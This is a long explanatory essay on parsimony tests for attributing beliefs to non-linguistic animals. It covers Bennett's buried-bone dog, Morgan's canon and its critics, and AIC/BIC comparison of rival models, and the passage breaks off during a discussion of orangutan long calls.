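# Parsimony tests for attributing beliefs to non-linguistic animals and AI agents

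## What the test asks: the dog and the buried bone

A parsimony test for belief is a procedure for deciding how much thought an observer may attribute to an animal or machine from its behaviour alone. The observer starts with something the animal does and two explanations of it, one of which attributes more thought to the animal. The observer would rather avoid this richer explanation, so the question is whether any behaviour could require it.

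The version with the longest history in philosophy concerns beliefs about the past and beliefs about how things go in general, both of which philosophers have used to distinguish humans from other animals. Nietzsche described grazing cattle as fettered to the moment, and Hoerl (2008), in *On Being Stuck in Time*, suggests that the real source of this intuition is a line of reasoning about a dog and a bone. In the example, which comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a dog buries a bone and later returns to dig in the same place, and the question is why it digs there.

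### Two explanations of the digging

In the richer explanation, the dog wants the bone and has two beliefs, "I buried a bone here" and "buried bones stay put". Together, these beliefs imply that the bone is still here, so digging here is a way to get it.

Anyone who explains the digging by the dog's belief that it buried a bone also has to attribute a second, general belief to the dog, that buried bones stay where they are put. Suppose the dog buried the bone on Monday and digs on Wednesday. Digging is worthwhile only if the bone is still there on Wednesday, and the belief about Monday gives the dog no reason to think so without the general belief. A dog that believed buried bones dissolve overnight could remember Monday perfectly and still have no reason to dig. The general belief can't explain the digging by itself either, because a dog that believed only that buried bones stay put wouldn't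 know where to dig.

The thinner explanation uses neither. Burying the bone on Monday put the dog into a lasting state that represents a bone as being in that spot. On Wednesday the dog wants a bone, is still in that state, and digs. Monday's burying matters only as the cause of the state, and nothing in the dog's mind is about Monday. Smith (1982), in *Bennett's beliefs*, called this kind of account an undercutting explanation. In a passage that Hoerl quotes, he says it posits the past acquisition of a present-tensed belief and then relies on the general tendency of states to persist.

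In this explanation, the past event is the cause of a belief rather than the content of one. The general belief about bones is replaced by a fact about the dog, that its states tend to last until something changes them. An observer needs both facts to explain the digging, but the dog doesn't need to know either of them.

Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, draws the same distinction with a different dog, one that hides from a man because he looks like someone who kicked it the day before. The kick explains why the dog now believes that this man is dangerous, but it can have that effect without the dog thinking "someone like this kicked me yesterday". If the dog hides from everyone who resembles a past attacker, its behaviour fits a generalization, but Bennett argues that this falls far short of believing the generalization.

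### What counts as a belief

In both explanations the dog has something more than a reflex, so "belief" needs a definition that doesn't depend on speech. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, use a common definition in which beliefs are informational states, whose function is to carry information about how the world is or could be, and desires are motivational states, whose function is to rank the ways the world could be. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes how these states arise and lead to action. Perception and inference produce beliefs, deprivation and pain produce desires, beliefs and desires together produce further desires, and the lowest-level desires move the body. He adds that an automaton could in principle have states organised in this way.

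On this account, the mark of a belief is that it isn't tied to any single behaviour. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer. By contrast, ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest are responding to the smell of oleic acid, and an observer who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict almost exactly what it will do next. Starzak and Newen see no belief there. They are nearly as strict with the piping plover, a shorebird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. A plover can learn that a particular person is harmless. But once it has classed someone near the nest as a predator, it always performs the same display, so it has learned only when to start a fixed routine. They also think that states can be more or less belief-like, since their links to routines can be looser or tighter.

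On either explanation, the dog's state regarding the buried bone must be able to lead to actions other than digging, depending on what the dog wants and what else it has learned. Otherwise, the state would not be a belief of any kind.

The argument uses three more terms. A past-directed belief is a belief that something happened earlier, such as "I buried a bone here". A general belief is about all or most cases of a kind, such as "buried bones stay put". A present-tensed state represents only how things are now, whatever past event caused it. Hoerl thinks the term "present-tensed" is slightly wrong because it suggests that the dog contrasts the present with other times, when the whole appeal of the thinner explanation is that it doesn't require the dog to have any notion of other times. He would say that the state has no tense at all. He also notes that some accounts of belief would not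 count such a state as a belief, which is a reason to prefer the neutral word "state". The usual label is acceptable if it is understood not to imply a contrast with other times.

All these definitions depend on a state's content, which is what would make the state true or false. If a neighbour digs up the bone on Tuesday, then on Wednesday "I buried a bone here" is still true, but "There is a bone here" is false. The two explanations therefore attribute states with different content to the dog, even though they predict the same digging on Wednesday.

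### Belief and desire come in pairs

We can't infer a belief from behaviour alone. Bennett illustrates this in *Looking Back Over 45 Years of Work* with a digging dog. Wanting a bone explains why the dog digs only if it also thinks there is a bone in that place, and that belief explains the digging only if the dog wants a bone.

If behaviour only ever reveals a belief and a desire together, an observer can make almost any belief fit by choosing a suitable desire. The dog may be digging because it wants the bone and thinks the bone is down there, or because it wants somewhere cool to lie and thinks the soil is damp. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, calls this the "libertine procedure" and dismisses it as worthless. It predicts nothing, because it puts no limit on how the animal's beliefs and desires at one time relate to those at another, and it leaves no room for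 the animal to be wrong.

Bennett's remedy is to restrict both the beliefs and the desires that an observer may attribute. He ties beliefs to sensory input. The observer needs a theory of what the animal is likely to believe in a given environment with its sense organs in a given condition, and may not invent beliefs that the animal had no way of acquiring. He assumes that desires are stable or change slowly, unless there is a visible reason for a faster change, as when an animal that wanted food an hour ago has since gorged itself. Applied together over a long run of behaviour, these restrictions produce a theory that can fail, because it predicts what the animal will do. One dig proves very little because, as Bennett (1991) says in *How to read minds in behavior*, an observer with a single episode can interpret it only by guessing what would happen on other occasions.

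If an animal's basic desires changed quickly and with no outward sign, its behaviour would be unpredictable and this sort of explanation wouldn't work. Bennett thinks evolution has prevented such animals from existing. He concedes, following Daniel Dennett, that two slightly different accounts of an animal's mind may sometimes both fit, with no fact about which is correct.

These restrictions rule out the explanations involving the damp soil and the annoyed owner. A dog that digs on cold days as well as hot ones, and only where bones have been buried, is not looking for somewhere cool to lie. But the restrictions don't separate the two explanations that matter here. In both, the dog has the same desire, and its state traces back to the same event, a burial in which it took part. Bennett argues that only beliefs about means to ends connect directly with what an animal wants and does, and that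 an observer has to attribute every other belief by way of those. The dog's means-to-end belief is that digging here will get the bone, and this rests on the belief that there is a bone here. Both explanations include these two beliefs. They differ over whether anything further back, such as the burial, is also something the dog believes or only part of its history.

### Speech, and doubts about content

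If the dog could speak a language with a past tense and words like "all" and "most", it could say "I buried a bone here" on one occasion and "buried bones stay put" on another, giving a listener separate evidence for each belief. Bennett sets speech aside anyway, for two reasons. First, much thought is evident without language, and we need to explain how. Second, an observer can recognise noises as language, as sounds by which somebody means something, only by finding out some of what the speaker thinks and wants independently of language. If that's right, attributing thoughts from speech depends on attributing them from other behaviour, so starting with speech would assume part of what needs explaining.

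The test depends on the assumption that some animals have beliefs and that an observer can say roughly what they are. Some philosophers doubt that animals without language have beliefs with definite content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* presents Donald Davidson's argument that a belief is about something only as part of a vast network of other beliefs, which nobody has grounds to attribute to an animal without speech. Stich gives the example of a dog, Fido, who paws at the spot where his master buried a meaty bone. He argues that because Fido can't tell real bones from convincing fakes, Fido has no belief that a human sentence about bones would capture. This objection is less of a problem for the test than it first seems, because both explanations of the digging use the word "bone", and it is equally inexact in each.

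### Bennett's changes of mind

Bennett came to the problem through Kant in 1963. In *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (1986), he recalls asking himself why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid doesn't thereby show that it thinks there is acid behind it, and finding no answer. *Rationality* appeared in 1964. Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, explains that Bennett starts with honeybees, whose dances carry information about where food is, and adds imaginary abilities one by one until the bees deserve to count as rational. These abilities include dancing about the past and denying what another bee has danced.

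Bennett concluded in the book that creatures without language cannot manifest general beliefs or beliefs about the past, and he inferred from this that they cannot have such beliefs. He also argued that a creature cannot have either kind of belief without the other.

In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett criticised and withdrew the argument because he had come to think that a sufficiently varied range of behaviour might warrant the two attributions. Smith defended the original argument in a 1982 paper. In the 1986 preface, Bennett partly reversed his position. He called the retraction "too hasty" and said that the 1964 arguments still seemed to him worth considering, but he did not claim that they succeed.

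Two years later, in *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett left open whether anything other than language could provide evidence of general thoughts or thoughts about the past, though his hunch was that nothing could. He had also become more careful about inferring that an animal cannot have a thought from the fact that it cannot show it. He still thought that having a thought must be connected in some way to being able to express it in behaviour, but admitted that he didn't know how. If the thinner explanation covers everything a dog does, an observer has no warrant for attributing a belief about the past. Concluding that the dog lacks the belief requires a further premise, and Bennett never claimed to have a satisfactory account of it.

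### The steps in order

1. Write out both explanations in full, with the same desires and the same history of perception in each, and compare them for economy, on the rule that one should attribute no more, and nothing higher, than the behaviour requires.
2. Try to explain the behaviour without the past-directed belief, using a present-tensed state that the earlier event caused and that has lasted since.
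3. Try to explain it without the general belief, by checking whether the animal needs to believe the generalization or only behaves in line with it.
4. If both beliefs are still standing, find out whether they are separate states, since two beliefs that affect behaviour only in combination (joint manifestation) give an observer no obvious reason to count two.

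## Judging which explanation is more economical

The first step of the test is to write out both explanations and compare them for economy, so an observer needs some idea of what makes one more economical than the other. Researchers' disagreements about animal behaviour all seem to Bennett to take the same form. Someone explains the data with a hypothesis about the animal's mind, and someone else replies that a hypothesis that attributes less to the animal would explain the data just as well. Bennett calls the hypothesis that attributes more the "higher" one. He has no general definition of "higher", but he describes three ways one explanation can be higher than another.

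An explanation can be higher because it attributes a mind at all. When a lizard shoots out its tongue at a fly, it may want the fly and think that this is the way to catch it, or a certain visual stimulus may simply trigger the movement, through wiring or habit. An explanation can also be higher because it attributes more complex thoughts. Bennett's example is the richer explanation of the dog's digging. Finally, an explanation can be higher because the thoughts it attributes are about things the animal can't perceive. A monkey that gives a leopard call may want its companions to climb trees, or it may want them to think that a leopard is nearby. The two desires are about equally complex, but the first is about movements, which the monkey can see, and the second is about a belief, which it can't.

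These measures can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation that doesn't refer to a mind may need forty separate rules to cover behavior that a single belief would explain, which makes it lower by one measure but more complicated by another. Much of the argument about economy concerns cases like this.

### One belief against dozens of rules

Bennett works through such a case in his 1991 paper. An animal makes a particular noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle that fills at least 1% of its visual field. The noise may be a fixed response to that sight, or the animal may want its group to be safe, think it has seen a predator, and call to warn the others.

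To test whether the call is a fixed response to the black patch, an observer presents the patch again while changing everything else. If the animal still calls, that supports the fixed response. But the animal may also call at a certain smell, a certain rustling in the grass, and other stimuli, each of which requires another stimulus-response rule. After dozens of such discoveries, the observer has a long list of rules and no explanation of why it includes these stimuli and not others.

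The items on the list may have nothing in common. Or the observer may have missed something that was present every time, such as a faint smell or a high-pitched sound, in which case one stimulus-response rule covers all the calls. A third possibility is that the occasions share no sight, sound or smell, but all give the animal evidence that a predator is nearby. If so, and if no simpler description covers them, Bennett thinks we may say the animal believes a predator is nearby.

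Under the unification rule, an observer may attribute the belief that P only if the observer needs P to describe the group of situations in which the behaviour occurs, and no simpler description would do. The rule settles both whether the animal has a belief and what the belief is, because the observer derives its content from what those situations have in common.

The situations must have evidence of a predator in common, rather than an actual predator. A predator the animal couldn't detect wouldn't make it call, and the animal can call when there is no predator. In the paper that contains his three senses of "higher", Bennett allows for mistakes with what he calls a comparison set. His example is food. The comparison set for an episode contains the situations that resemble the present one as far as the animal can sense, and in which it can do something to get food. A cat that pounces on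 a rubber mouse gets no food, but the same movement would have fed it in most situations that look like that to a cat, so the pounce belongs with its other attempts to get food.

Whether situations share a sensory feature depends on the animal's senses, not ours. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett imagines an animal that seems to recognise fear in others across scenes that look quite different to us. If the animal detects the same characteristic smell in all of them, its behaviour is a response to that smell, and we don't need to say that it recognises fear.

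Bennett's *Thoughtful Brutes* describes research on cockerels by Peter Marler and his colleagues at Rockefeller University. A cockerel that saw an apparent predator was most likely to give an alarm call if there was a female of its own species in the next cage. It was less likely to call if the neighbour was another male, and almost certain not to if the cage was empty or held a bird of another species. The call is therefore not a simple reflex to the sight of a predator. But it might be a fixed response to seeing a predator and a female together, because Marler told Bennett that the cockerel could see into the next cage when it saw the predator. Bennett wanted to know what the bird would do with only indirect evidence of a female next door, and whether experience could change what it treated as evidence. He guessed that the explanation would be slightly more complicated wiring.

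The unification rule also rules out attributing beliefs to a thermostat. A single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, accounts for everything the thermostat does, so we should not explain its behavior by saying that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. Bennett takes the same view of a chameleon catching flies, if one simple causal link turns out to connect the fly's position to the direction of the chameleon's tongue. He regards the legitimacy of explanations by belief and desire as a matter of degree. They are fully legitimate when the pattern they describe involves thousands of different mechanisms, illegitimate when it corresponds to just one, and so-so in between.

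The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, under Bennett's condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies could never be catching them on purpose. Bennett accepts this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, and says he would think worse of his theory if it implied anything else. But if a creature makes one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of clue, that variety is enough to satisfy his condition.

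An observer can apply this test without looking inside the animal. If an animal runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, it would be very surprising if one mechanism controlled all of that behavior.

### When both explanations involve thoughts

The unification rule works the same way when both explanations attribute mental states to the animal. Suppose a monkey's call makes its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to believe a leopard is nearby, or it may equally want them in the trees and have learned that the call gets them there. If it sometimes calls when they are already in the trees, it may want them to stay there.

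Bennett thinks that attributing a belief about beliefs to the caller adds to the explanation only if its companions respond in many different ways. Depending on where they are and what state they are in, they might run, search, freeze, climb or dig, and each response would have to be sensible for an animal that knew of a predator. An observer who wanted to keep beliefs out of the caller's thoughts would then have to attribute a desire that the others run in one condition, search in another, freeze in a third, and so on. It is simpler to suppose that the caller wants them to act appropriately to the presence of a predator. Bennett thinks this is as close as an observer can get to attributing, to an animal without language, a desire that others believe something.

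But Bennett notes that the different responses all keep the companions from being eaten, so the caller may have learned only that calling has this effect. To avoid this problem, he replaces the predators with an invented object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. A call that tells the others about a Quark has no single result for the caller to want. Bennett admits that real nonhuman animals may not do anything like this.

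Bennett applies the same standard to an experiment by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. They showed chimpanzees videotapes of a person whose task had gone wrong, and then pictures of possible continuations, only one of which showed the person fixing the problem. Premack took success at choosing this picture as evidence that the chimpanzee knew what the person wanted. Bennett thinks it shows only that the chimpanzee could predict what the person would do, for example that he would tie the ends together if the rope broke. If the chimpanzee had hundreds of such predictions, and could bring them into a manageable order only through a few beliefs about what the person thought and wanted, then the richer explanation would be more economical. But the experiment did not show that the chimpanzee had so many predictions.

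By this standard, attributing to the dog a belief that it buried a bone doesn't help to explain why it digs. The dog may dig where it buried a bone, where it saw another dog bury one, or where it can smell one. In each case it has evidence that a bone is there now, but "I buried a bone here" fits only some of them. Even if the dog digs only where it has buried something, a present-tensed state that only a burial can cause would explain the digging too. Bennett allows an exception if an observer has separate evidence that a dog can come to believe a bone is there only through beliefs about the burial and about buried bones. Without such evidence, he says, the simpler explanation should be preferred.

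### From rule to advice

Bennett changed his mind about why the more economical explanation should be preferred. He calls the rule against attributing more than the behaviour requires the "economy rule". In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, his chapter in a volume edited by Carolyn Ristau, he accepts the rule in the form known as Morgan's canon. He takes the canon from Dennett, who combined it with the principle that an animal will, other things being equal, do what it thinks will achieve its goals. Together these give a two-stage test. The observer first finds out whether the animal does what a rational animal with the supposed belief and desire would do, and then looks for a lower hypothesis that would explain the same behaviour. Bennett says that the study of animal minds would be possible without the canon, but too undisciplined to be worth doing.

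In the 1991 paper, Bennett writes that he had accepted the economy rule for years but now thinks that "no deep truth underlies it". Perhaps the rule rests on the idea that we should assume a thing has no internal structure until we have evidence that it does, but he asks why anyone should believe that. He still thinks the rule gives good results. For example, when a chimpanzee called Sherman made the sign for a rake to another chimpanzee, Austin, some researchers took this to mean that Sherman wanted Austin to think that Sherman wanted the rake. Bennett still thinks it right to say only that Sherman wanted Austin to bring the rake, but he no longer believes that the economy rule is what makes this right.

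Bennett's argument depends on whether the two explanations predict different behaviour. If they do, researchers should look for behaviour that fits only one of them, or set up an experiment to produce it, and the result should decide the matter. They can use economy only to judge which explanation to expect to succeed, and perhaps which to adopt in the meantime. Favouring the more economical explanation is usually sensible, but only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple. It would be a mistake on a planet where most goal-seeking involved sophisticated thought. Bennett thinks it may be a mistake even here for very young children and, as the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested to him, for chimpanzees.

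Some rival explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Bennett's example is an animal that can compare the sizes of small groups. On the lower hypothesis, it has the concepts of one, two, three and equality in number, but not the concept of four. On the higher hypothesis, it also has the concept of four, but can use it only to compare groups of four with other groups. No behaviour could distinguish the two hypotheses, because the higher one includes a blockage that prevents the extra concept from making any further difference.

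Bennett prefers the lower hypothesis here, but not because it is lower. The higher one attributes two extra things to the animal, a concept and a blockage, and nothing justifies either. Researchers might develop a theory of how the animal's beliefs lead to one another, and find that the smoothest account of its grasp of one, two and three implied that it also had the concept of four. If they also had evidence of a family of obstacles in its thinking to which this blockage would naturally belong, Bennett would choose the higher hypothesis. He admits that the example is fanciful, but the principle that extra complexity needs justification is familiar in any science.

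Anyone can protect a richer explanation from testing by restricting what the extra mental state can do. For example, someone might insist that a dog remembers burying a bone but can use the memory only to go back and dig. This dog would behave exactly like a dog that represents only that the bone is there now, and the richer explanation now requires both a memory and a reason why the dog can't use it for anything else. Without the restriction, the memory should affect other behavior too, and we can again test the two explanations against each other.

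### Morgan's canon and its critics

The principle that Bennett demoted comes from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British scientist who wanted to make the study of animal minds rigorous. In 1894 Morgan wrote that we must never attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one lower in the psychological scale. One of his examples was his dog, which opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, explains that the dog first lifted the latch by accident and the movement later became a habit. A visitor who saw only the learned movement might have thought that the dog understood latches.

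Psychologists today mostly treat Morgan's canon as a rule in favour of simple explanations. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls this a misrepresentation and traces it back as far as 1899. Morgan himself warned, with good reason, that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A seemingly simple explanation often appeals to something familiar from human life. For example, "the dog knows how the latch works" is much shorter than an account of how the dog learned to open the latch gradually, through a series of accidents.

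Morgan's reason for the canon came from evolution. According to Halina, the historian Gregory Radick thinks Morgan came to base it on the idea that evolution can vary minds without constraint, so another species' mind may be very unlike ours. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) consider his argument good, though most philosophers have considered it fatally flawed. They identify two assumptions behind it. Morgan assumed that any organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a lower faculty is enough to explain some behaviour, the animal has that faculty whether or not it has a higher one, and a higher one would have evolved only by doing something the lower one couldn't. The behaviour is therefore no evidence that a higher faculty evolved.

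This is a reason to look for the higher faculty where it would make a difference, but a much weaker reason to deny that the faculty is at work in a particular action. People who can reason about locks may open their front door from habit, and they may also use reasoning where habit would have been enough. Clatterbuck and Sober say they want to locate the argument within Morgan's wider framework, and that defending the canon isn't their main aim.

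The philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick have criticised the canon as a general principle of simplicity. Halina draws on both to show that "simple" can mean several things, such as having the fewest cognitive processes or requiring the fewest evolutionary changes, and that these can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both solve a problem that their more distant relatives can't, and that humans solve it by causal reasoning. If chimpanzees also reason causally, the ability could have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If they solve it some other way, causal reasoning had to evolve in one line and a different solution in the other. The hypothesis that attributes more to the chimpanzee's mind therefore requires fewer evolutionary changes. The canon doesn't specify which kind of simplicity counts, so an observer who wants the simpler hypothesis has to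 say which one they mean.

Fitzpatrick and others think that the canon impedes research and that researchers should weaken or abandon it. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, the introduction to a special section of the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, includes a similar complaint that general principles of this kind won't end the long stalemate over whether animals reason.

Another complaint is that the canon works like giving the richer explanation a prior probability of zero. A prior probability is how likely someone thinks a hypothesis is before seeing the evidence. To update it, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose an observer gives the richer explanation a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the animal then does something twenty times as probable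 under the richer explanation as under the simpler one. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. An observer who starts at zero will still be at zero after the same evidence, because multiplying zero by twenty gives zero.

Morgan allowed a higher explanation whenever no lower one would do, so it is unfair to accuse him of literally giving higher explanations a prior probability of zero. But the criticism is fair of someone who responds to every awkward result by adding to the lower explanation. Such additions are nearly always possible, so this person will never admit that the lower explanation has failed, and a higher one has no more chance than if its prior were zero.

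The best defence of the canon limits it to cases where researchers already know that a species has the simpler ability. Halina points out that learning by association, or linking events that occur together, is found in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If a species is known to learn this way, it makes sense to rule out association before concluding that the animal has a more sophisticated ability. Researchers who do this are in effect giving a high prior probability to an ability they know the animal has, and they don't need to believe that nature prefers lower faculties.

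In *Simple minds*, Cecilia Heyes (2012) warns against "association-blindness", the failure even to consider association as an explanation of complex behaviour, and argues that association also plays a large part in complex human behaviour. She warns equally against "simple-mindedness", the assumption that associative explanations are automatically better than more cognitive ones, which she traces to Morgan's canon. Her position therefore supports testing associative explanations seriously, but not favouring them in advance.

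Halina also describes the canon as a possible safeguard against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to animals. Thomas objects that Morgan expected researchers to examine their own minds first and then reason by analogy about animals' minds, which builds some anthropomorphism into the method. A 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists found that they don't appear to use the canon to separate associative from cognitive explanations, although philosophers often criticise them as if they did.

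Under the context-specific defence, how much the dog's two additional beliefs count against an explanation depends on what else researchers know about dogs. If researchers had good evidence from other tasks that dogs think about past events, including the past-directed belief would no longer count heavily against the explanation.

### Measuring economy with statistics

With enough observations, researchers can measure how economical each explanation is. They write each explanation as a statistical model that gives a probability to each thing the animal might do, then fit the model to what the animal did by adjusting the model's parameters, the quantities that the theory leaves open. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, because they can match accidental features of the data, so a fair comparison has to penalize them.

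The two most common ways of charging are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and ln L is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better on both criteria.

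In an invented case, a dog makes 120 searches, choosing each time between two places. The present-tensed model has two parameters, one for how strongly the dog's stored state guides its choice and one for how quickly that state fades. The richer model adds two more, one for the effect of the dog's belief about when it buried the bone and one for the effect of its belief about how long such bones last. The log-likelihood is -70 for the present-tensed model and -66 for the richer one. A model in which the dog chooses at random would have a log-likelihood of about -83.

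| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-tensed | 2 | -70 | 4 + 140 = 144 | 9.6 + 140 = 149.6 |
| Richer | 4 | -66 | 8 + 132 = 140 | 19.1 + 132 = 151.1 |

The richer model's better fit improves its score by 8 points on either criterion. The AIC penalty is 2 points per parameter, or 4 for the two additional parameters, so the richer model scores better by 4 points. Under BIC, the penalty per parameter is ln 120, or about 4.8. The two additional parameters then add a penalty of about 9.6, and the richer model scores worse by about 1.6 points.

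The two criteria give different results because they estimate different things. AIC estimates how well each fitted model would predict a new set of searches. An extra parameter worsens those predictions only because researchers have to estimate it from limited data, and a penalty of 2 points allows for this on average. BIC approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over all the values its parameters might have had. A model with more parameters spreads its probability over more possibilities. As data accumulate, a shrinking share of those possibilities remains plausible, so the penalty for each parameter grows with the number of observations.

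This matters in practice when the present-tensed model is true. The richer model's two extra parameters would still fit some noise, so in large samples AIC would prefer it about 13.5% of the time. With 120 searches, BIC would do so less than 1% of the time, but it is more likely than AIC to miss a small but real effect. Someone mainly worried about attributing too much to animals has a reason to prefer BIC, while someone who wants the best forecast of the dog's next search has a reason to prefer AIC.

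Neither score is decisive in this example. If the two models were equally probable at the start, the difference in BIC would amount to odds of only about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the present-tensed model. More searches would help. If the richer model kept the same advantage per search, it would have the better BIC from around 150 searches, and at 240 it would be ahead by 5 points.

But the two additional parameters might describe either a dog with beliefs about when it buried a bone and how long bones last, or a dog with no such beliefs, whose present-tensed state fades at different rates for different kinds of bone. If both descriptions use the same equations, they get the same scores, so an observer can't use the statistics to choose between them. The statistics can show that a dog's choices depend on the age and kind of the bone, which a simpler model had left out, but not whether this dependence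 is a belief about the past.

Counting parameters also gives a different result from Morgan's canon in the alarm-call case. The canon favors dozens of stimulus-response rules over a belief because the rules are psychologically lower, but each rule needs at least one parameter. Suppose that twelve kinds of clue affect five kinds of response. A model in which each clue acts directly on each response needs sixty links. A model in which all the clues change a single internal state, which then affects all the responses, needs only seventeen. Attributing a state to the animal may therefore be the economical choice, much as Bennett's unification rule would lead us to expect. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober proposes an empirical procedure for testing models with such an intermediate variable against models without one. He applies it to a conditioning experiment and to the question of whether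 chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

### An inner state or only a pattern

Even if the model with the intermediate variable is more economical, there may not be a single thing inside the animal that corresponds to the variable. At the end of his 1991 paper, Bennett asks whether we mean that there is such a thing when we attribute a belief, and he leaves the question unanswered. On one view, the attribution describes an inner state, and behaviour is only evidence for it. On the other view, it describes a complicated pattern in behaviour, and any animal whose behaviour fits the pattern has the belief.

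Bennett noticed that his wording sometimes implied that the animal had an inner state. He had written that if observers can unite the situations in which an animal calls only by mentioning a predator, this is evidence that the situations are united "for the animal itself". To stay neutral, he says, he should have written only that observers may use this unity when they describe the animal's thoughts.

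Bennett then imagines that researchers find out exactly how the animal produces its behavior. Its brain contains thousands of different but interrelated mechanisms, each connecting one kind of input with one kind of output, and no single thing in the animal is responsible for the whole pattern. Would we still say that the animal believes there is a predator nearby? Bennett reports that he is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?"

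That answer fits with his treatment of the thermostat, which has no beliefs because it has only one mechanism. But having many mechanisms isn't sufficient either. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett describes a man called Joe who hates about forty of the cities he knows, which are exactly the ones with a ward system of government. Joe hates each city for a different reason, and the wards are a coincidence. The generalization about wards is true of Joe so far, but it doesn't explain any of his hatreds or give us reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards. An animal that had thousands of food-getting mechanisms by luck would be like Joe. If it has them because they got food for its ancestors, or if it can learn from experience what gets food, then an observer has some reason to expect it to seek food in ways nobody has yet seen. Bennett requires any attribution that is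 supposed to explain behaviour to support such expectations, and an attribution can do this without naming any inner item.

The claim that a dog has a present-tensed state and no past-directed belief means different things depending on whether beliefs are inner states or patterns in behaviour. If they are inner states, two dogs could behave alike in every possible situation while only one of them believed that it had buried a bone, and economy would be at best a guide to which kind of dog we had. If they are patterns in behaviour, the two dogs would not differ in what they believed. Bennett's treatment of the animal that may lack the concept of four makes more sense if beliefs are inner states, since he allows that a theory of the animal's internal workings could show that it has the concept after all.

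## Trying to explain the behaviour without a belief about the past

Parsimony can favour a more economical explanation only if that explanation accounts for the behaviour. Bennett described the general form of such an explanation in *Linguistic Behaviour*. In a sentence that Hoerl quotes, Bennett says that a more economical attribution, in which "the past is only introduced causally", can challenge the attribution of a belief about the past. Smith's undercutting explanation adds that the state produced by the past cause tends to persist, so the animal is still in that state when it acts.

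An observer can build an undercutting explanation in four steps:

1. Name the past event that the animal remembers in the richer explanation. For the dog, this is Monday's burial. The animal must have perceived the event or taken part in it, because the event now has to work as a cause.
2. Name the state that the event produced, and describe its content without mentioning the event. "There is a bone under this bush" will do. "The bone I buried is under this bush" won't, because it is true only if the dog buried the bone.
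3. Say why the state lasted until the animal acted, and what would have ended it. The dog's state lasts because nothing has replaced it. It would have ended if the dog had eaten the bone or seen someone take it.
4. Check that the state predicts the same behaviour as the richer explanation, given the same desires. This includes predicting when the animal will do nothing.

The fourth step is easy to skip. Suppose the dog watches a neighbour dig up the bone on Tuesday. In the richer explanation, the dog still believes that it buried a bone under the bush on Monday, but now also believes that the neighbour took it. In the thinner explanation, seeing the neighbour dig changes the dog's state to one that represents no bone under the bush. Both explanations predict that the dog won't dig there on Wednesday, although only the richer one includes a belief about the past.

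The third step is the easiest to abuse. An observer who waits to see how long the dog keeps returning, and then says that its state lasts exactly that long, has predicted nothing. The observer must be able to specify in advance what will end the state.

### Keeping time out of the state

Hoerl's point that the remaining state has no tense matters for the second step. An observer who describes the dog's state as "there is a bone here now", using "now" in our sense, no longer attributes a belief about Monday to the dog but still attributes to it the ability to think about other times.

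The philosopher John Campbell would allow some creatures a primitive grasp of past and future that covers only a very short span of time. Hoerl discusses Campbell's view that, for example, a young child who knows the routine of a visit to the doctor has a "now" that refers to a time within that routine. The child can tell which parts of the visit come earlier and later, but may be unable to say whether she went to the doctor more recently than to a fast-food restaurant.

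Suppose a child acts out three events, A, B and C, in the right order. Campbell holds that she can think about their order and locate herself within it. Hoerl replies with another undercutting explanation, that she may simply have learned to think of A, then B, then C. Her thoughts would come in the right order without any of them being about the order, much as someone can hum a tune correctly without being able to say which note comes fourth.

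### Temporal updating and temporal reasoning

Hoerl and McCormack (2019), in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, turn this strategy into a general account of animal minds. A creature capable of temporal reasoning can think about the past and the future, understand events as happening at particular times that never recur, and use the order of past events to work out how things are now. A creature capable only of temporal updating has a model of the world as it is now. When new information arrives or an internal timer reaches a certain state, the model changes, and each version replaces the one before.

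Hoerl and McCormack claim that animals other than humans only update a model of the present. Infants and many animals do respond to how long a sound or a delay lasts, but Hoerl and McCormack distinguish this sensitivity to duration from the ability to locate events before and after one another. A creature can react differently to a long tone and a short one without any idea of when either began.

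Their treatment of orangutans shows how far the strategy can go. Male orangutans give long calls in the evening, and van Schaik and colleagues found that the direction of a male's call predicted better than chance which way he would travel the next day. Females then stayed at a constant distance from him, while other males moved further away. Two commentators, Kaufmann and Cahen, suggested that the male was communicating his travel plans and that the others used them to plan their own travel.

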